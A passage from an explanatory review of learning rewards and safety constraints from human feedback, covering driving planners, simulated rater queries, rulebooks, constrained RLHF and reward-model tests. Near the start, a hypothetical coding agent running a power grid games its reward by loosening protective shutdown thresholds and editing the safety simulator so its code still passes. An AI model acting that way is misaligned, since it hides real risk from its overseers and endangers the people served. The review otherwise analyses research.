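$$\text{bits needed} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}} \times D_{KL}\big(\text{threshold} \,\|\, \text{result of an arbitrary reward}\big)$$

The second factor compares two weighted coins. One coin's chance of heads is the threshold, and the other's is roughly the result of an arbitrary reward. The first factor usually makes the requirement so large. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the worlds the agent might find itself in, and $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest of these averages. If each outcome is possible in few of those worlds, the proxy has to identify good outcomes for a vast number of situations. With a threshold of 0.5, an arbitrary-reward result of 0.01 and a $p_{\text{att}}$ of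 one in a billion, the proxy needs about 2.3 billion bits. A choice between two clips supplies at most one bit, so that would take at least 2.3 billion labels.

In one imagined example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them. It also edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Every measure improves, but the risk of a huge blackout grows.

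The theorem is a better guide to a future system that runs a power grid or a hospital than to today's driving planners. It assumes that the reward depends only on outcomes, stays fixed while the agent learns about the world, and is independent from one group of outcomes to the next. The last assumption is strong, because people's values are far more regular than that. Under the theorem's conditions, random behaviour is also safe, which may be nearly true of a power grid that human operators still control but is plainly false of a car at motorway speed. A planner that chooses a five-second path also has far fewer ways to reshape the world than the agent in the theorem.

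Marklund and colleagues also prove that for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy and a level of optimisation that beats the best ignorant policy, as long as some of the best ignorant policies would turn out better than others. But the proof doesn't show a developer how to find that level. Marklund and colleagues propose continually updating the reward with new feedback, which would break the assumption that the reward is fixed, but they haven't tested this.

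### Training on the Rater Feedback Score

The clearest driving example is *Poutine*, the planner that won Waymo's 2025 competition. Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) first trained a vision-language model to imitate 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's rare situations. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on the 479 frames with public ratings, using the RFS as the reward. The competition also ranked entries by RFS. On the hidden test set, the score rose from 7.91 before reinforcement learning to 7.99 after it.

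The test scenes were new to the planner, so it hadn't simply memorised the rated frames. In a separate run, Rowe and colleagues trained on 416 of the frames, and the score also rose on the other 63. These results are good evidence that a few hundred rated scenes are enough to raise the RFS on unfamiliar ones. Xu and colleagues credit Poutine's gain largely to using the same measure for training and testing. AutoVLA, another entry, gained less from reinforcement learning that rewarded it for staying close to the recorded path.

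The gain in score is much weaker evidence of better driving. If a plan gets full marks despite passing a cyclist too closely, it gets them in both training and the test. In Gao and colleagues' terms, the competition measured the proxy reward and had no gold reward. The gain is also small. If every scene counted equally, raising about 20 of the 1,505 test scenes from the minimum of 4 to a perfect 10 would account for all of it.

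The RFS has one advantage over a neural reward model as a training target. It can't exceed 10, and in each training scene its highest value lies on or near a path that a person rated at least 6. Training therefore pulls the planner towards behaviour that people have rated, and most of the room for error comes from the distance allowed around that path. This makes a collapse like the one in the lorry example less likely in the rated scenes, but it doesn't protect against one in new scenes, where the planner has to generalise from what it learned.

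Sun and colleagues' labellers found added threats in the highest-scoring plans from a rebuilt Poutine, which shows that a plan can have a high RFS and still be dangerous. The finding doesn't show whether reinforcement learning reduced or increased the danger. To find out, raters would have to judge plans from before and after that training without knowing which was which.

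## Can raters judge dangerous cases before they happen?

New labels on a policy's latest behaviour can correct over-optimisation, but raters can only label what they see. The most important labels concern events that are too rare to record often and too dangerous to stage, such as a car moving into the path of a hidden lorry. The usual solution is to simulate these events and ask people to judge them. How well this works depends on who or what chooses the scenes and how faithful the simulation is.

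### Searching for scenes worth asking about

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed a method called ReQueST in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. An agent first moves around its environment, often at random, and a simulator learns from the recordings to predict what follows each action. The method then searches the simulator for imaginary trajectories worth showing to a user, who labels each moment as good, unsafe or neutral. A reward model learns from these labels, and the search and labelling repeat with the updated model until the user is satisfied. The agent acts in the real environment only after this training, using the simulator and the reward model to plan ahead.

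The search looks for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the probability that the simulator gives the trajectory, $J(\tau)$ is a measure of how useful its labels would be, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic it has to be. Calculating the true usefulness of a label is impractical, so ReQueST uses four substitutes and generates a separate trajectory for each.

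| What the search looks for | Why a label there is useful |
|---|---|
| Disagreement among several reward models | It is likely to change the scores |
| High predicted reward | It can reveal behaviour that the model overrates |
| Low predicted reward | It adds examples of danger, which are otherwise scarce |
| Difference from what the user has already labelled | It covers neglected situations |

The logarithm keeps the penalty for rare events small, so the search can find them easily. If the simulator puts a hidden lorry in one scene in 10,000, including it adds a penalty of 9.2$\lambda$, and a one-in-a-million event adds only 13.8$\lambda$. Random sampling would take about 10,000 scenes to find the first and a million to find the second. But if the simulator gives the lorry a probability of zero, the penalty is infinite for any positive $\lambda$.

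In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a map and avoid a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in use. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe position correctly, and the agent never entered the trap. Reward models that learned only from the agent's real movements classified none of the unsafe positions correctly, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST also exposed an error in the reward model before it could do harm. After learning from a few demonstrations, the model gave high rewards for moving up and to the right, even past the goal. ReQueST's search for high rewards therefore produced positions in the far corner, and the user marked them as neutral.

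This test suited the method because the search could place the agent anywhere on the map, including inside the trap. When the starting point stayed the same, ReQueST did no better than the ordinary methods. Also, the "users" were programs that answered from the true reward.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with real people in a three-dimensional game. The agent had to collect three apples without falling off the edge of an arena. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the simulator. Contractors spent another 10 hours labelling 700 imagined clips by drawing curves to show how good each moment was. The agent collected two apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent collected all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times while learning.

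ReQueST reduced falls during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and the remaining falls were all the contractors' own mistakes. Leaving recordings with falls out of the training data made no significant difference to the agent's safety, because the contractors had given low scores for coming close to the edge. This works only when raters can see the danger approaching. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where everything looks safe until the grip opens. Similarly, a lorry beyond the crest of a hill is hidden until it is close.

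### Asking whether a clip was safe

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, July 2026) introduces DROPJ, a method that replaces the search with a person. The team, from Southampton and King's College London, tested it on a car-racing video game. A user drives in a learned simulator with the arrow keys for ten episodes of about 30 seconds each, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. Software then cuts the drives into short clips and shows them in pairs. The rater says whether each clip is safe and, only if both are, which one is better. The reason for a preference, which the team calls its justification, is here either safety or something else, such as speed.

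The justification changes the probability that the reward model learns to predict. If only one clip is safe, the target probability of preferring it is 1. If both are safe, the target for the better one is 0.75. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a target of $\mu$ leads to a reward gap of $\ln(\mu/(1-\mu))$, so the gap is about 1.1 for an ordinary preference and has no fixed limit for a safety preference. Unanimous choices alone don't show how much is at stake, and the justification partly solves this by recording whether the rater chose a clip for safety or for another reason. But the developer still chooses the 0.75 target, much as Waymo chooses its deductions.

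The next table shows the team's results from varying that number while keeping the safety target at 1. The figures come from Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues' *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, the conference version of the work. The game score adds 10 points for each new patch of track and subtracts 1 for each step on the grass or kerb.

| Target for an ordinary preference | Implied reward gap | Average game score | Share of steps on grass or kerb |
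|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1,986 | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 2,097 | 0.0% |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 2,034 | 1.1% |
| 1 | No limit | 2,423 | 6.3% |

The last row treats all preferences alike, as ordinary preference learning does. Compared with that baseline, a target of 0.75 kept the car off the grass but lowered the score by 13%, because the car slowed down for bends. Each figure is an average over only ten drives.

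The July paper also compares the new method, DROPJ, with ReQueST. ReQueST's best model took about 102 minutes of labelling, plus 242 minutes of waiting for the search to generate clips. DROPJ took 66 minutes of labelling and 5 minutes of driving. With the same kind of labels, clips from a person's driving led to higher scores than clips from the search, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.06), and the time on grass didn't differ detectably. Replacing those labels with justified preferences raised the score (p = 0.0002) and reduced the time on grass (p = 0.015). The safety gain therefore seems to come from asking raters for justified preferences rather than from having a person generate the clips.

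One person provided most of the labels, and the best model needed 500 queries. A second person answered the same questions, and a model trained on those answers scored 2,086 and never touched the grass. This supports the method's reliability, but it is little evidence of how a wider range of people would answer, since both people followed the same protocol.

The results were less clear when the team added potholes and other cars. Raters answered up to 1,500 queries, naming the most serious hazard in each pair before stating a preference. With both potholes and cars present, lowering the target for ordinary preferences to 0.75 reduced collisions with cars but increased contact with grass and potholes. The team explains that ordinary preferences also contained information about safety, because raters marked down clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle it had not yet reached.

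Small changes to the targets had large effects. When the target for avoiding grass fell from 1 to 0.98, the car hit no other cars and very few potholes, but left the road more often. One likely reason is that 0.98 limits the reward gap to 3.9 points, while 1 sets no limit. Hazards can also affect one another. Lowering the target for avoiding cars made the car hit more potholes too, because collisions pushed it into them.

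A theorem in the paper states that reward models trained this way prioritise safety. But its proof shows only that safety labels affect the model more when its predictions are uncertain, so enough progress could still outweigh an unsafe step. The basic version also records a tie whenever both clips are unsafe, so the model can't learn which of two bad outcomes is worse, even though those may be the only options left in an emergency.

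### When the simulator draws a scene badly

Learned simulators sometimes produce scenes that make no sense, so raters could skip a pair of clips. Both raters skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, and at least one skipped 210. Some pairs contained visual errors, and others were ambiguous, such as one in which one car was driving onto the grass and the other off it. When both raters answered, they disagreed on 2% of pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% of pairs in which both clips were safe.

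Skipping a pair is better than guessing its label. When the team deliberately corrupted labels on pairs with an unsafe clip, DROPJ still worked fairly well with up to 10% of those labels wrong but failed beyond 15%. However, skipping may remove the cases that matter most, because a simulator is likely to be least accurate at rendering situations that were rare in its training data. The version with obstacles needed more queries partly because its simulator made more errors and raters skipped more often. The 2% disagreement rate also excludes the scenes that raters found hardest to judge.

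A developer could reduce this problem by giving raters a button for "the picture is wrong", separate from the one for "can't decide". The developer could then see where the simulator needs more data, and the learner could still use the undecided answers.

### Taking over before the crash

People can also judge danger while a system is driving. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, had a person supervise a car in a driving simulator. Software drew the path the car would follow over the next second if it kept taking the same action. If the path led to a crash, the person took over with a gamepad.

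Many earlier methods teach the correction only for the situation where the person took over. Cai and colleagues also assume that the person would prefer the same correction at each of the next four predicted steps, which cover 0.4 seconds of driving. One takeover therefore produces preference labels for several dangerous positions that the car never reached. The assumption becomes less reliable further into the future. If the person steers left to avoid a cyclist, steering left is probably still right 0.4 seconds later, but after two seconds it could put the car in the oncoming lane. In the experiments, four steps worked best, and much longer horizons made the car drive worse.

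After 10,000 training steps, of which the person drove 29%, the car completed 76% of test drives without help. The best earlier method reached 46%, with the person driving 49% of the time. The human expert completed 95%. In a separate experiment, a trained network took the person's place. The car then succeeded in 81% of drives with the predicted preferences and 42% without them. With the preferences but no imitation of the expert's driving, it succeeded in 4%.

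This method trains the policy directly, so it doesn't produce a reward model that could score another car. The method also depends on the supervisor seeing the danger in time and making the right correction. A simpler path predictor that treats all other traffic as stationary worked almost as well (78%), but it couldn't warn a supervisor that a cyclist was about to swerve. On a real road, one second's warning would leave very little time to take over.

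### Learning from simulated crashes without raters

Labels can also come from a simulator. In *RELACS*, Çakar, Hamdan and colleagues built a dataset of alternative drives in the CARLA driving simulator, for example by telling the car to turn the wrong way or not to brake. They then trained a model to score driving from video alone, including the penalty for infractions and the distance travelled.

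The table shows the average scores for real driving videos from YouTube, alongside those of Vista, a rival measure based on video prediction.

| Video | RELACS | Vista |
|---|---|---|
| Expert driving | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Near crash | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Crash | 0.54 | 0.87 |

A model that learned from simulated crashes can therefore rank real ones in roughly the right order. But it scores near crashes much closer to expert driving than to crashes, which suggests that its scores reflect outcomes more than decisions.

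A simulator can detect a collision more reliably than a rater watching a short clip, but either raters or the programmer must still set the penalties. It would make sense to use the simulator to determine physical facts, and save raters' time for cases where the outcome is clear but people disagree about whether the driving was acceptable.

### What the simulator and the rater miss

Raters can skip a simulated scene that looks broken, but they are unlikely to notice errors in one that looks right. Suppose a lorry travelling at 80 kilometres per hour can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs about 49 metres to stop. A simulator that let it brake at 8 metres per second squared would stop it in 31 metres. Raters would then approve overtaking manoeuvres that would cause a crash on a real road.

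The simulators in these studies were small and had obvious faults. In one version of the apple game, the agent had to avoid certain blocks. If the blocks were out of view at the start, the simulator generated some in arbitrary places, so Rahtz and colleagues changed the starting positions. Their simulator also didn't stay accurate long enough to test a finished agent in it. Developers can now train on far more data. Kazantzidis and colleagues mention V-JEPA 2, a recent model trained on more than a million hours of video. Even that much ordinary footage may contain few examples of a particular kind of crash.

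A search can find only the dangers that its simulator can produce. In ReQueST's test on handwritten digits, for example, the reward model had to cope with digits missing from its training environment, but the simulator had already learned from images of all ten. The Southampton team likewise sometimes drove dangerously when recording data for its simulator. Training inside the simulator then caused no real accidents, but someone first had to supply examples of dangerous driving. The team suggests using past failures or controlled ones, such as a vehicle rolling gently into foam barriers. A collision like that could teach a simulator about hitting an obstacle, but little about how a frightened cyclist reacts to a close pass.

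Raters also miss things that the people in a scene would feel. In the racing game, they watched small images from above, in clips lasting about 0.6 seconds at the speed of play. They could see whether a car was on the grass, but could not feel how fast it was approaching a bend. Headsets could help with speed, but changing from text to video or virtual reality can change people's moral judgements, so developers would have to check whether the answers had become more accurate.

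### Choosing questions when labels are few

Uncertainty seems the obvious guide to which scenes raters should see, but measuring it is hard. ReQueST trains four networks on the same labels from different random starting points, and measures how far each network's prediction is from their average. Suppose the four networks estimate the probability that two scenes are unsafe:

| Scene | Estimates | Disagreement (average KL divergence) |
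|---|---|---|
| Passing a cyclist through a narrow gap | 30%, 50%, 50%, 70% | 0.04 |
| Overtaking just before a crest | 2%, 2%, 2%, 2% | 0 |

A search for cases where the four networks disagree would select the cyclist. But the networks may agree about the crest only because they share a mistake, and the search would then miss it. Shared mistakes also make ensembles less effective at limiting over-optimisation of the reward model.

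Searching for manoeuvres with high predicted reward is a better way to find this mistake, because a manoeuvre that the model confidently overrates gets a high score. The search can still miss one if other manoeuvres score higher, and the rater will approve the overtake if the clip ends before the lorry appears.

No single kind of query was best in Reddy and colleagues' experiments. Leaving out uncertain cases hurt performance in digit recognition and navigation. In car racing, leaving out low-reward cases hurt the most, because driving off the road was otherwise rare in the data. Novelty was a poor guide to importance there, because most labelled clips showed a moving car and searching for novel clips produced ones of a car standing still.

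A person can have a better sense than an automated search of which cases matter. By one measure of diversity, clips from the Southampton user's driving scored 25.6, against 14.4 for ReQueST's. But ReQueST reached a few kinds of situation that the user never did. The team says these were probably rare and didn't need priority, which is reasonable for a racing game but would be a dangerous assumption for a real car. Its other suggestion, which is more useful for safety, is to have a person drive first and then run a few rounds of automated search for what they missed.

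To catch slips, the team also tested asking raters to recheck any answer that several reward models didn't predict. Raters would also be asked to recheck a correct answer about the crest, since all the models predict that the overtake is safe, and a tired rater might change it. A second rater who hasn't seen the models' predictions should settle such cases.

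## Should safety be learned from preferences or fixed by rules?

Asking people better questions gives a reward model more evidence about danger, but the model still has to learn from their labels how much safety matters. A developer can instead specify some of that in advance. The main designs differ in how they treat a dangerous path.

| Design | Treatment of a dangerous path |
|---|---|
| One learned reward | It gets a low score if the labels taught the model to give one, and enough progress can make up for it |
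| Ranked rulebook | It ranks below every path that breaks only less important rules |
| Learned reward inside fixed constraints | Any path that breaks a constraint ranks below all those that comply, and preferences decide among the rest |
| Separate models of benefit and harm | Harm gets its own score, and the developer sets a limit on it |

### How a rulebook ranks paths

A rulebook is a set of driving rules with an order of priority. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) tested a rulebook written by experts at the driverless-car company Motional. It has 14 rules, and avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users comes first. Each rule has a formula that measures how badly a path breaks it. The rulebook compares two paths by the most important rule that each one breaks. The better path is the one for which that rule is less important or, if the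 rule is the same for both, the one that breaks it less badly.

A hypothetical rulebook for a car ranks four rules from most to least important: hit nobody, leave cyclists 1.5 metres, stay in lane, and make reasonable progress. When the car is behind a cyclist, a close pass breaks the second rule, a wide pass the third, and waiting the fourth. The car will therefore wait even when the other lane is empty, much as EPDMS penalises sensible departures from the lane. Swapping the last two rules fixes this, and the first rule still forbids a wide pass into a lorry. An engineer can find the fault by reading the list and predict what the repair will do, which is rarely possible with a neural reward model.

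### What the crowd preferred

Helou and colleagues built 92 simulated traffic scenarios and showed raters pairs of videos of a car driving through the same scenario in two ways. The 65 raters, recruited online, each reported more than 20,000 miles of driving in North America. They judged which drive was more reasonable in 1,682 pairs, giving 40,560 judgements in total, or about 24 per pair. The team fitted a Bradley–Terry model to all the judgements to decide which drive in each pair counted as better.

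The table shows how much raters agreed and how often two models picked the better drive. The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was one of the models the team trained on the judgements.

| Share of raters in the majority | Pairs | Rulebook correct | Random forest correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 57% | 61% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 66% | 65% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 72% | 76% |
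| 80–90% | 268 | 75% | 83% |
| Over 90% | 763 | 87% | 93% |
| All pairs | 1,682 | 78% | 82% |

The median rater agreed with the team's labels 84% of the time. Simpler learned models did about as well as the rulebook, with logistic regression scoring 79% and a single decision tree 76%. The rulebook's result is impressive because its writers had not seen the data. But the learned models took the rulebook's 14 violation scores as their only inputs, so the study compares two ways of weighing the same rules and doesn't compare rules with learning from scratch.

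The rulebook couldn't rank 118 of the pairs. In most of these, one drive's main fault was passing too close to a vehicle on the left and the other's was passing too close on the right, and the experts had given neither rule priority. In the rest, neither drive broke any rule. Raters often preferred one drive anyway, and in one left-against-right pair, 11 of 14 chose the same drive. The team settled these pairs with a small decision tree trained on the judgements, and the table includes its answers. On the pairs the rulebook could rank without the tree, it was right 78.9% of the time.

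The random forest had a higher average but made a bad mistake on a pair that compared hitting a pedestrian with hitting a vehicle. The rulebook ranked hitting the vehicle as the better option, as did 29 of 34 raters, but the random forest and the logistic regression both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better. Collisions appeared in about 14% of all pairs, so the models had many examples to learn from.

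The rulebook made the opposite mistake when it treated a trivial breach as decisive. All 14 raters preferred a car that strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road to one that passed far too close to a vehicle on its right. The rulebook ranked them the other way round because it gives staying on the correct side priority over keeping a safe distance. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring breaches below a threshold learned from data.

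### What agreement with a crowd proves

If a rulebook agrees with raters, that is evidence that they will find its driving reasonable, but much weaker evidence that its rules prevent injuries. The videos didn't always show clearly whether a collision had occurred, and raters find speed hard to judge in a simulation. The other road users never reacted to the car, and the scenarios contained no cyclists, traffic lights or bad weather. Accuracy also counts every pair equally, so a model that got every pair with a collision wrong and every other pair right would score about 86%, higher than any model in the study.

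The disagreements are more useful because they show which rules need review. In one pair, the car changed lanes to stay further from a pedestrian on the pavement, and none of the 14 raters preferred that drive. The team took this as a sign that the rule might require too much distance. In another pair, 33 of 34 raters preferred the drive that scored worse on the rule for clearance from pedestrians in the road. The other drive was much faster, so the team concluded that the rule should depend more on speed.

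Physics supports the raters in the second case, since a faster car takes longer to stop and hits harder. In the first, the raters may have been right that the lane change was overcautious, or they may have underestimated how often people step off the kerb. Settling that would take data on how often pedestrians step out and whether a car at that distance can stop in time, rather than more votes.

### Letting preferences choose among compliant paths

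Another approach is to fix the rules and learn only what people prefer within them. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, in *A Preference Learning Approach to Develop Safe and Personalizable Autonomous Vehicles*, write traffic rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time such as "the car stops before it reaches the sign". From such a rule, software can calculate a margin for any path, which is positive if the path obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it. When a path has to meet two requirements with margins $m_1$ and $m_2$, its score is

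$$\min(w_1 m_1,\; w_2 m_2)$$

where the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are positive numbers learned from preferences.

Suppose a car passing a cyclist must leave at least 1.5 metres of clearance and go no faster than 50 kilometres per hour. The table gives the clearance margin in metres and the speed margin in tens of kilometres per hour.

| Pass | Clearance margin | Speed margin | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 0.2 and 1 |
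|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m at 48 km/h | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.8 m at 40 km/h | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 1.2 m at 30 km/h | −0.3 | 2.0 | −0.3 | −0.06 |

Changing the weights reverses the order of the two legal passes, so the system can adapt to a passenger who prefers more room or less speed. But a positive weight can't change the sign of a margin, so the illegal pass always scores below both. This holds for any path and any labels, whereas an ordinary reward model has no such guarantee outside its training data.

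The team tested the method in two simulated scenarios, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. For each, four people compared 50 pairs of paths that all obeyed the rules. The method predicted 71% of held-out answers at the stop sign and 81% at the crossing, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted 58% and 78%. The guarantee therefore did not reduce accuracy, at least with so few participants.

The team then paired paths that obeyed the stop sign with paths that broke the rule. The Bradley–Terry model ranked the compliant path higher in only 17% of these pairs, and a support vector machine, another standard classifier, did so in 15%. Chance would give 50%, so both models had learned something that favoured breaking the rule. This may be because raters liked gentle stops, and a model that extends this preference too far will favour not stopping at all. Adding 50 mixed pairs to the training data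 raised the figures to 94% and 98%. The new method scored 100% with or without them.

The guarantee covers only the ranking of paths, so the car can still be unsafe if it misjudges its distance from the cyclist or if nobody wrote a rule for the hazard. The guarantee also rules out justified exceptions, such as crossing a line to let an ambulance through. If a person prefers a rule-breaking path, no weights can reproduce that choice, and the method fits as many of the other answers as it can.

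### Scoring benefit and harm separately

Harm is often hard to define with a formula, especially for a chatbot. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) learns it from human judgements, separately from helpfulness. Raters checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it as safe or unsafe. They then ranked the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The team trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ on the harm labels.

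Raters agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of the time) than when a single answer had to cover both (62%). The safe and unsafe labels also gave the cost model a fixed zero point, which an ordinary reward model lacks. Training pushed the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe answers below it.

The team wanted the cost of every answer to be zero or less, but found this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. They settled for a limit on the average:

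$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

The developer chooses $d$, and a larger value makes the limit stricter. During training, the policy maximises $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda(\mathbb{E}[C] + d)$. The penalty weight $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once it is under. Adjusting $\lambda$ this way worked better than any of the seven fixed weights tested.

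The share of a small language model's answers that raters marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% after three rounds of training, and raters also found the model more helpful. That is a large improvement for a chatbot, but raters still marked about one answer in 41 as harmful. The test questions included many attempts to provoke harmful answers.

### Why an average limit can permit disasters

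A limit on average cost lets safe behaviour offset unsafe behaviour. Suppose the cost model gives a safe drive −1 and a fatal collision +7. An average cost limit of zero would then allow up to one drive in eight to end in a fatal collision. Limiting fatal collisions to one in a million drives would require a cost of about a million for each collision. Comparisons alone are unlikely to produce such a number, because even unanimous preferences don't show how bad the worse outcome is.

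When a safety limit applies to a model's average cost, very safe answers can offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model gives two answers with costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model passes, although the second answer is unsafe. They also took a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe, and trained it further with the average limit. This didn't make it any safer.

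Their remedy is to replace every negative cost with zero before averaging. The two answers then have costs of 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 exceeds the limit of zero. In theory, this is equivalent to requiring every answer to be safe, but training penalises only the unsafe answers that appear in its samples and that the cost model scores as unsafe. The change reduced the number of unsafe answers in the experiment where the average limit had failed.

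Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test on prompts kept out of training. If the $m$ answers have a mean cost $\bar{C}$ and a standard deviation $s$, the model passes only if

$$\bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the limit and $t$ depends on the confidence required. With a limit of zero, a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 2, a model passes at 95% confidence with 400 answers but fails with 100. If it fails, the algorithm returns no model at all, which is a sensible default for a hospital. But the test still concerns the average, and a sample of 400 has a 96% chance of missing a disaster that happens once in 10,000 cases. The standard deviation would then give no hint of it.

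RAD, a newer method from *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), uses the whole range of costs. It sorts the costs of the new policy's answers and those of the starting policy's answers from lowest to highest, then compares the two lists position by position. A developer can give extra weight to the most harmful answers, for instance by counting only the worst few per cent. The constraint requires a minimum total improvement but ignores positions where the new policy is worse, so it guarantees less severe harm only if no position gets worse. According to the paper, this is typically almost true by the end of training.

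The version of RAD that put all the weight on the worst answers gave safe answers 97% of the time, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, according to the cost model used in training. On unfamiliar harmful prompts, a separate language model judged RAD's answer better 29% of the time and Safe RLHF's better 25% of the time, but results varied too much between runs for this difference to be conclusive. This version was also less helpful. *Safe RLHF* and its successors all depend on a learned cost model, so a harm that the model doesn't detect counts as safe under any of these limits.

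An average limit suits some values, though. For example, the rule "No region should receive less than 40% of the kidneys" concerns an average, and people's choices between individual patients may not reveal it. A hospital could impose this rule as a constraint and use a learned reward for the remaining decisions. It would be wrong to treat collisions the same way, because other people's safe journeys don't compensate someone who is injured.

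### Two driving systems from 2025

Driving researchers have used preference methods for both style and safety. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced TrajHF, which adjusts a planner to a chosen driving style. The team, which included researchers from the carmaker Li Auto, chose an "aggressive" style. To identify situations that reveal a driver's style, they used moments when drivers had taken over from the automated system, sometimes because it was too conservative. They then collected 4,489 clips of aggressive human driving and rewarded the planner for staying close to the driver's path.

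In one example, people on foot or on bicycles and a parked vehicle are ahead in the car's lane, and another vehicle is approaching in the opposite lane. The original planner tends to stay behind. After training, it moves into the opposite lane to go round them. Five professional annotators compared paths from the two planners in 199 clips. They were asked which path better fitted the requested style, not which was safer, and they judged the trained planner's at least as good as the original's in 75% of comparisons.

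The paper also reports a score of 94 out of 100 on NAVSIM's original rule-based measure, the predecessor of EPDMS, and cites it as evidence that TrajHF respects safety constraints. That result came from a planner trained without Li Auto's data, so it doesn't show how safely the aggressive version drives. The results for the aggressive version cover its distance from human paths, the variety of its plans and its style, but not collisions.

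*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, relied mainly on rules. It trained a planner to choose among 8,192 standard paths, each scored mostly on NAVSIM's rule-based measure and partly on closeness to what the human driver did. The planner first learned to imitate these combined scores, and was then trained with direct preference optimisation on pairs of paths labelled without human raters. The preferred path in each pair had the highest combined score. The rejected path was the one closest to the human's among those that scored below 0.3 on the rules, so the rejected paths tended to look human but be dangerous.

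| Training signal | Avoids at-fault collisions | Stays on the drivable area | Overall rule-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human path only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 82.5 |
| Rules only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 88.8 |
| Both, then preference pairs | 98.5 | 98.1 | 90.0 |

The planner trained only on rules had the most collisions, even though a collision reduces the rule-based score. Shang and colleagues say it drove too aggressively because it didn't account for what the human driver was trying to do. Human driving therefore supplied something the rules lacked, at least for a planner that had to predict the scores from its sensors. The best version is still far from roadworthy, completing only 31% of routes on time and without a violation in a separate closed-loop test. The team also acknowledges that a fixed formula can't capture every risk, and that the labels are only as good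 as the rules and the simulator.

Both systems are described in terms of preferences, but neither learned safety from people's comparisons. TrajHF learned a style from recorded driving, and DriveDPO learned mostly from a formula. A buyer told that a car was "aligned with human preferences" would still need to ask which preferences were used and whether people had been asked to judge danger.

### Where each approach is stronger

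The best argument for rules is that they apply to cases nobody rated. A learned model can do well on familiar pairs and then, in five out of six unfamiliar ones, choose the car that runs the stop sign. Rules are also easier to challenge, because a cyclist who thinks a 1.5-metre passing distance is too small can object to that number but not to a weight buried in a neural network. In triage, a rule can exclude a patient's unit from the decision, as the First Geneva Convention requires, even if the medics who supplied the labels strongly favoured their own side.

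Defenders of learning can reply that people who write rules forget things. Motional's experts had no rule about yielding at a crosswalk, and nobody would have noticed a wrong number just by reading the list. Ranking 14 rules by hand takes 91 pairwise comparisons, and a wider range of roads would need many more rules. Context also matters in ways that are hard to write down. A gap that is generous at walking pace can be frightening at 80 kilometres per hour, and raters recognised this before the rule properly accounted for it.

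These arguments support using rules for grave harms that a system can measure, such as collisions, and preferences for choosing among the paths those rules allow. Raters' objections can then prompt engineers to revise a rule, but shouldn't override it automatically. Whoever sets the numbers in the rules still decides how much risk cyclists bear, as raters would if the system learned from their preferences instead.

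This division of labour fails when every available path breaks a rule, as in an unavoidable crash. A simple filter would reject every path, but the car would still have to take one. If the rules are ranked, the car can still select the least bad path, such as hitting a parked van rather than a pedestrian. Learned preferences are a poor substitute for ranked rules here because the labels seldom cover such cases, and Waymo's rating procedure, for example, leaves them out.

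## How can a learned reward be tested before anyone relies on it?

The easiest test of a reward model is held-out accuracy. It can rule out a bad model, but the earlier experiments with simulated robots show that a high score doesn't make a reward safe to train on. More demanding tests use unfamiliar cases, compare the reward with another standard, or train policies on it and watch what they do.

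### Harder questions

The largest public tests are for language models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six areas. Most come with one correct answer and three wrong ones, and a reward model passes if it scores the correct answer highest, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them.

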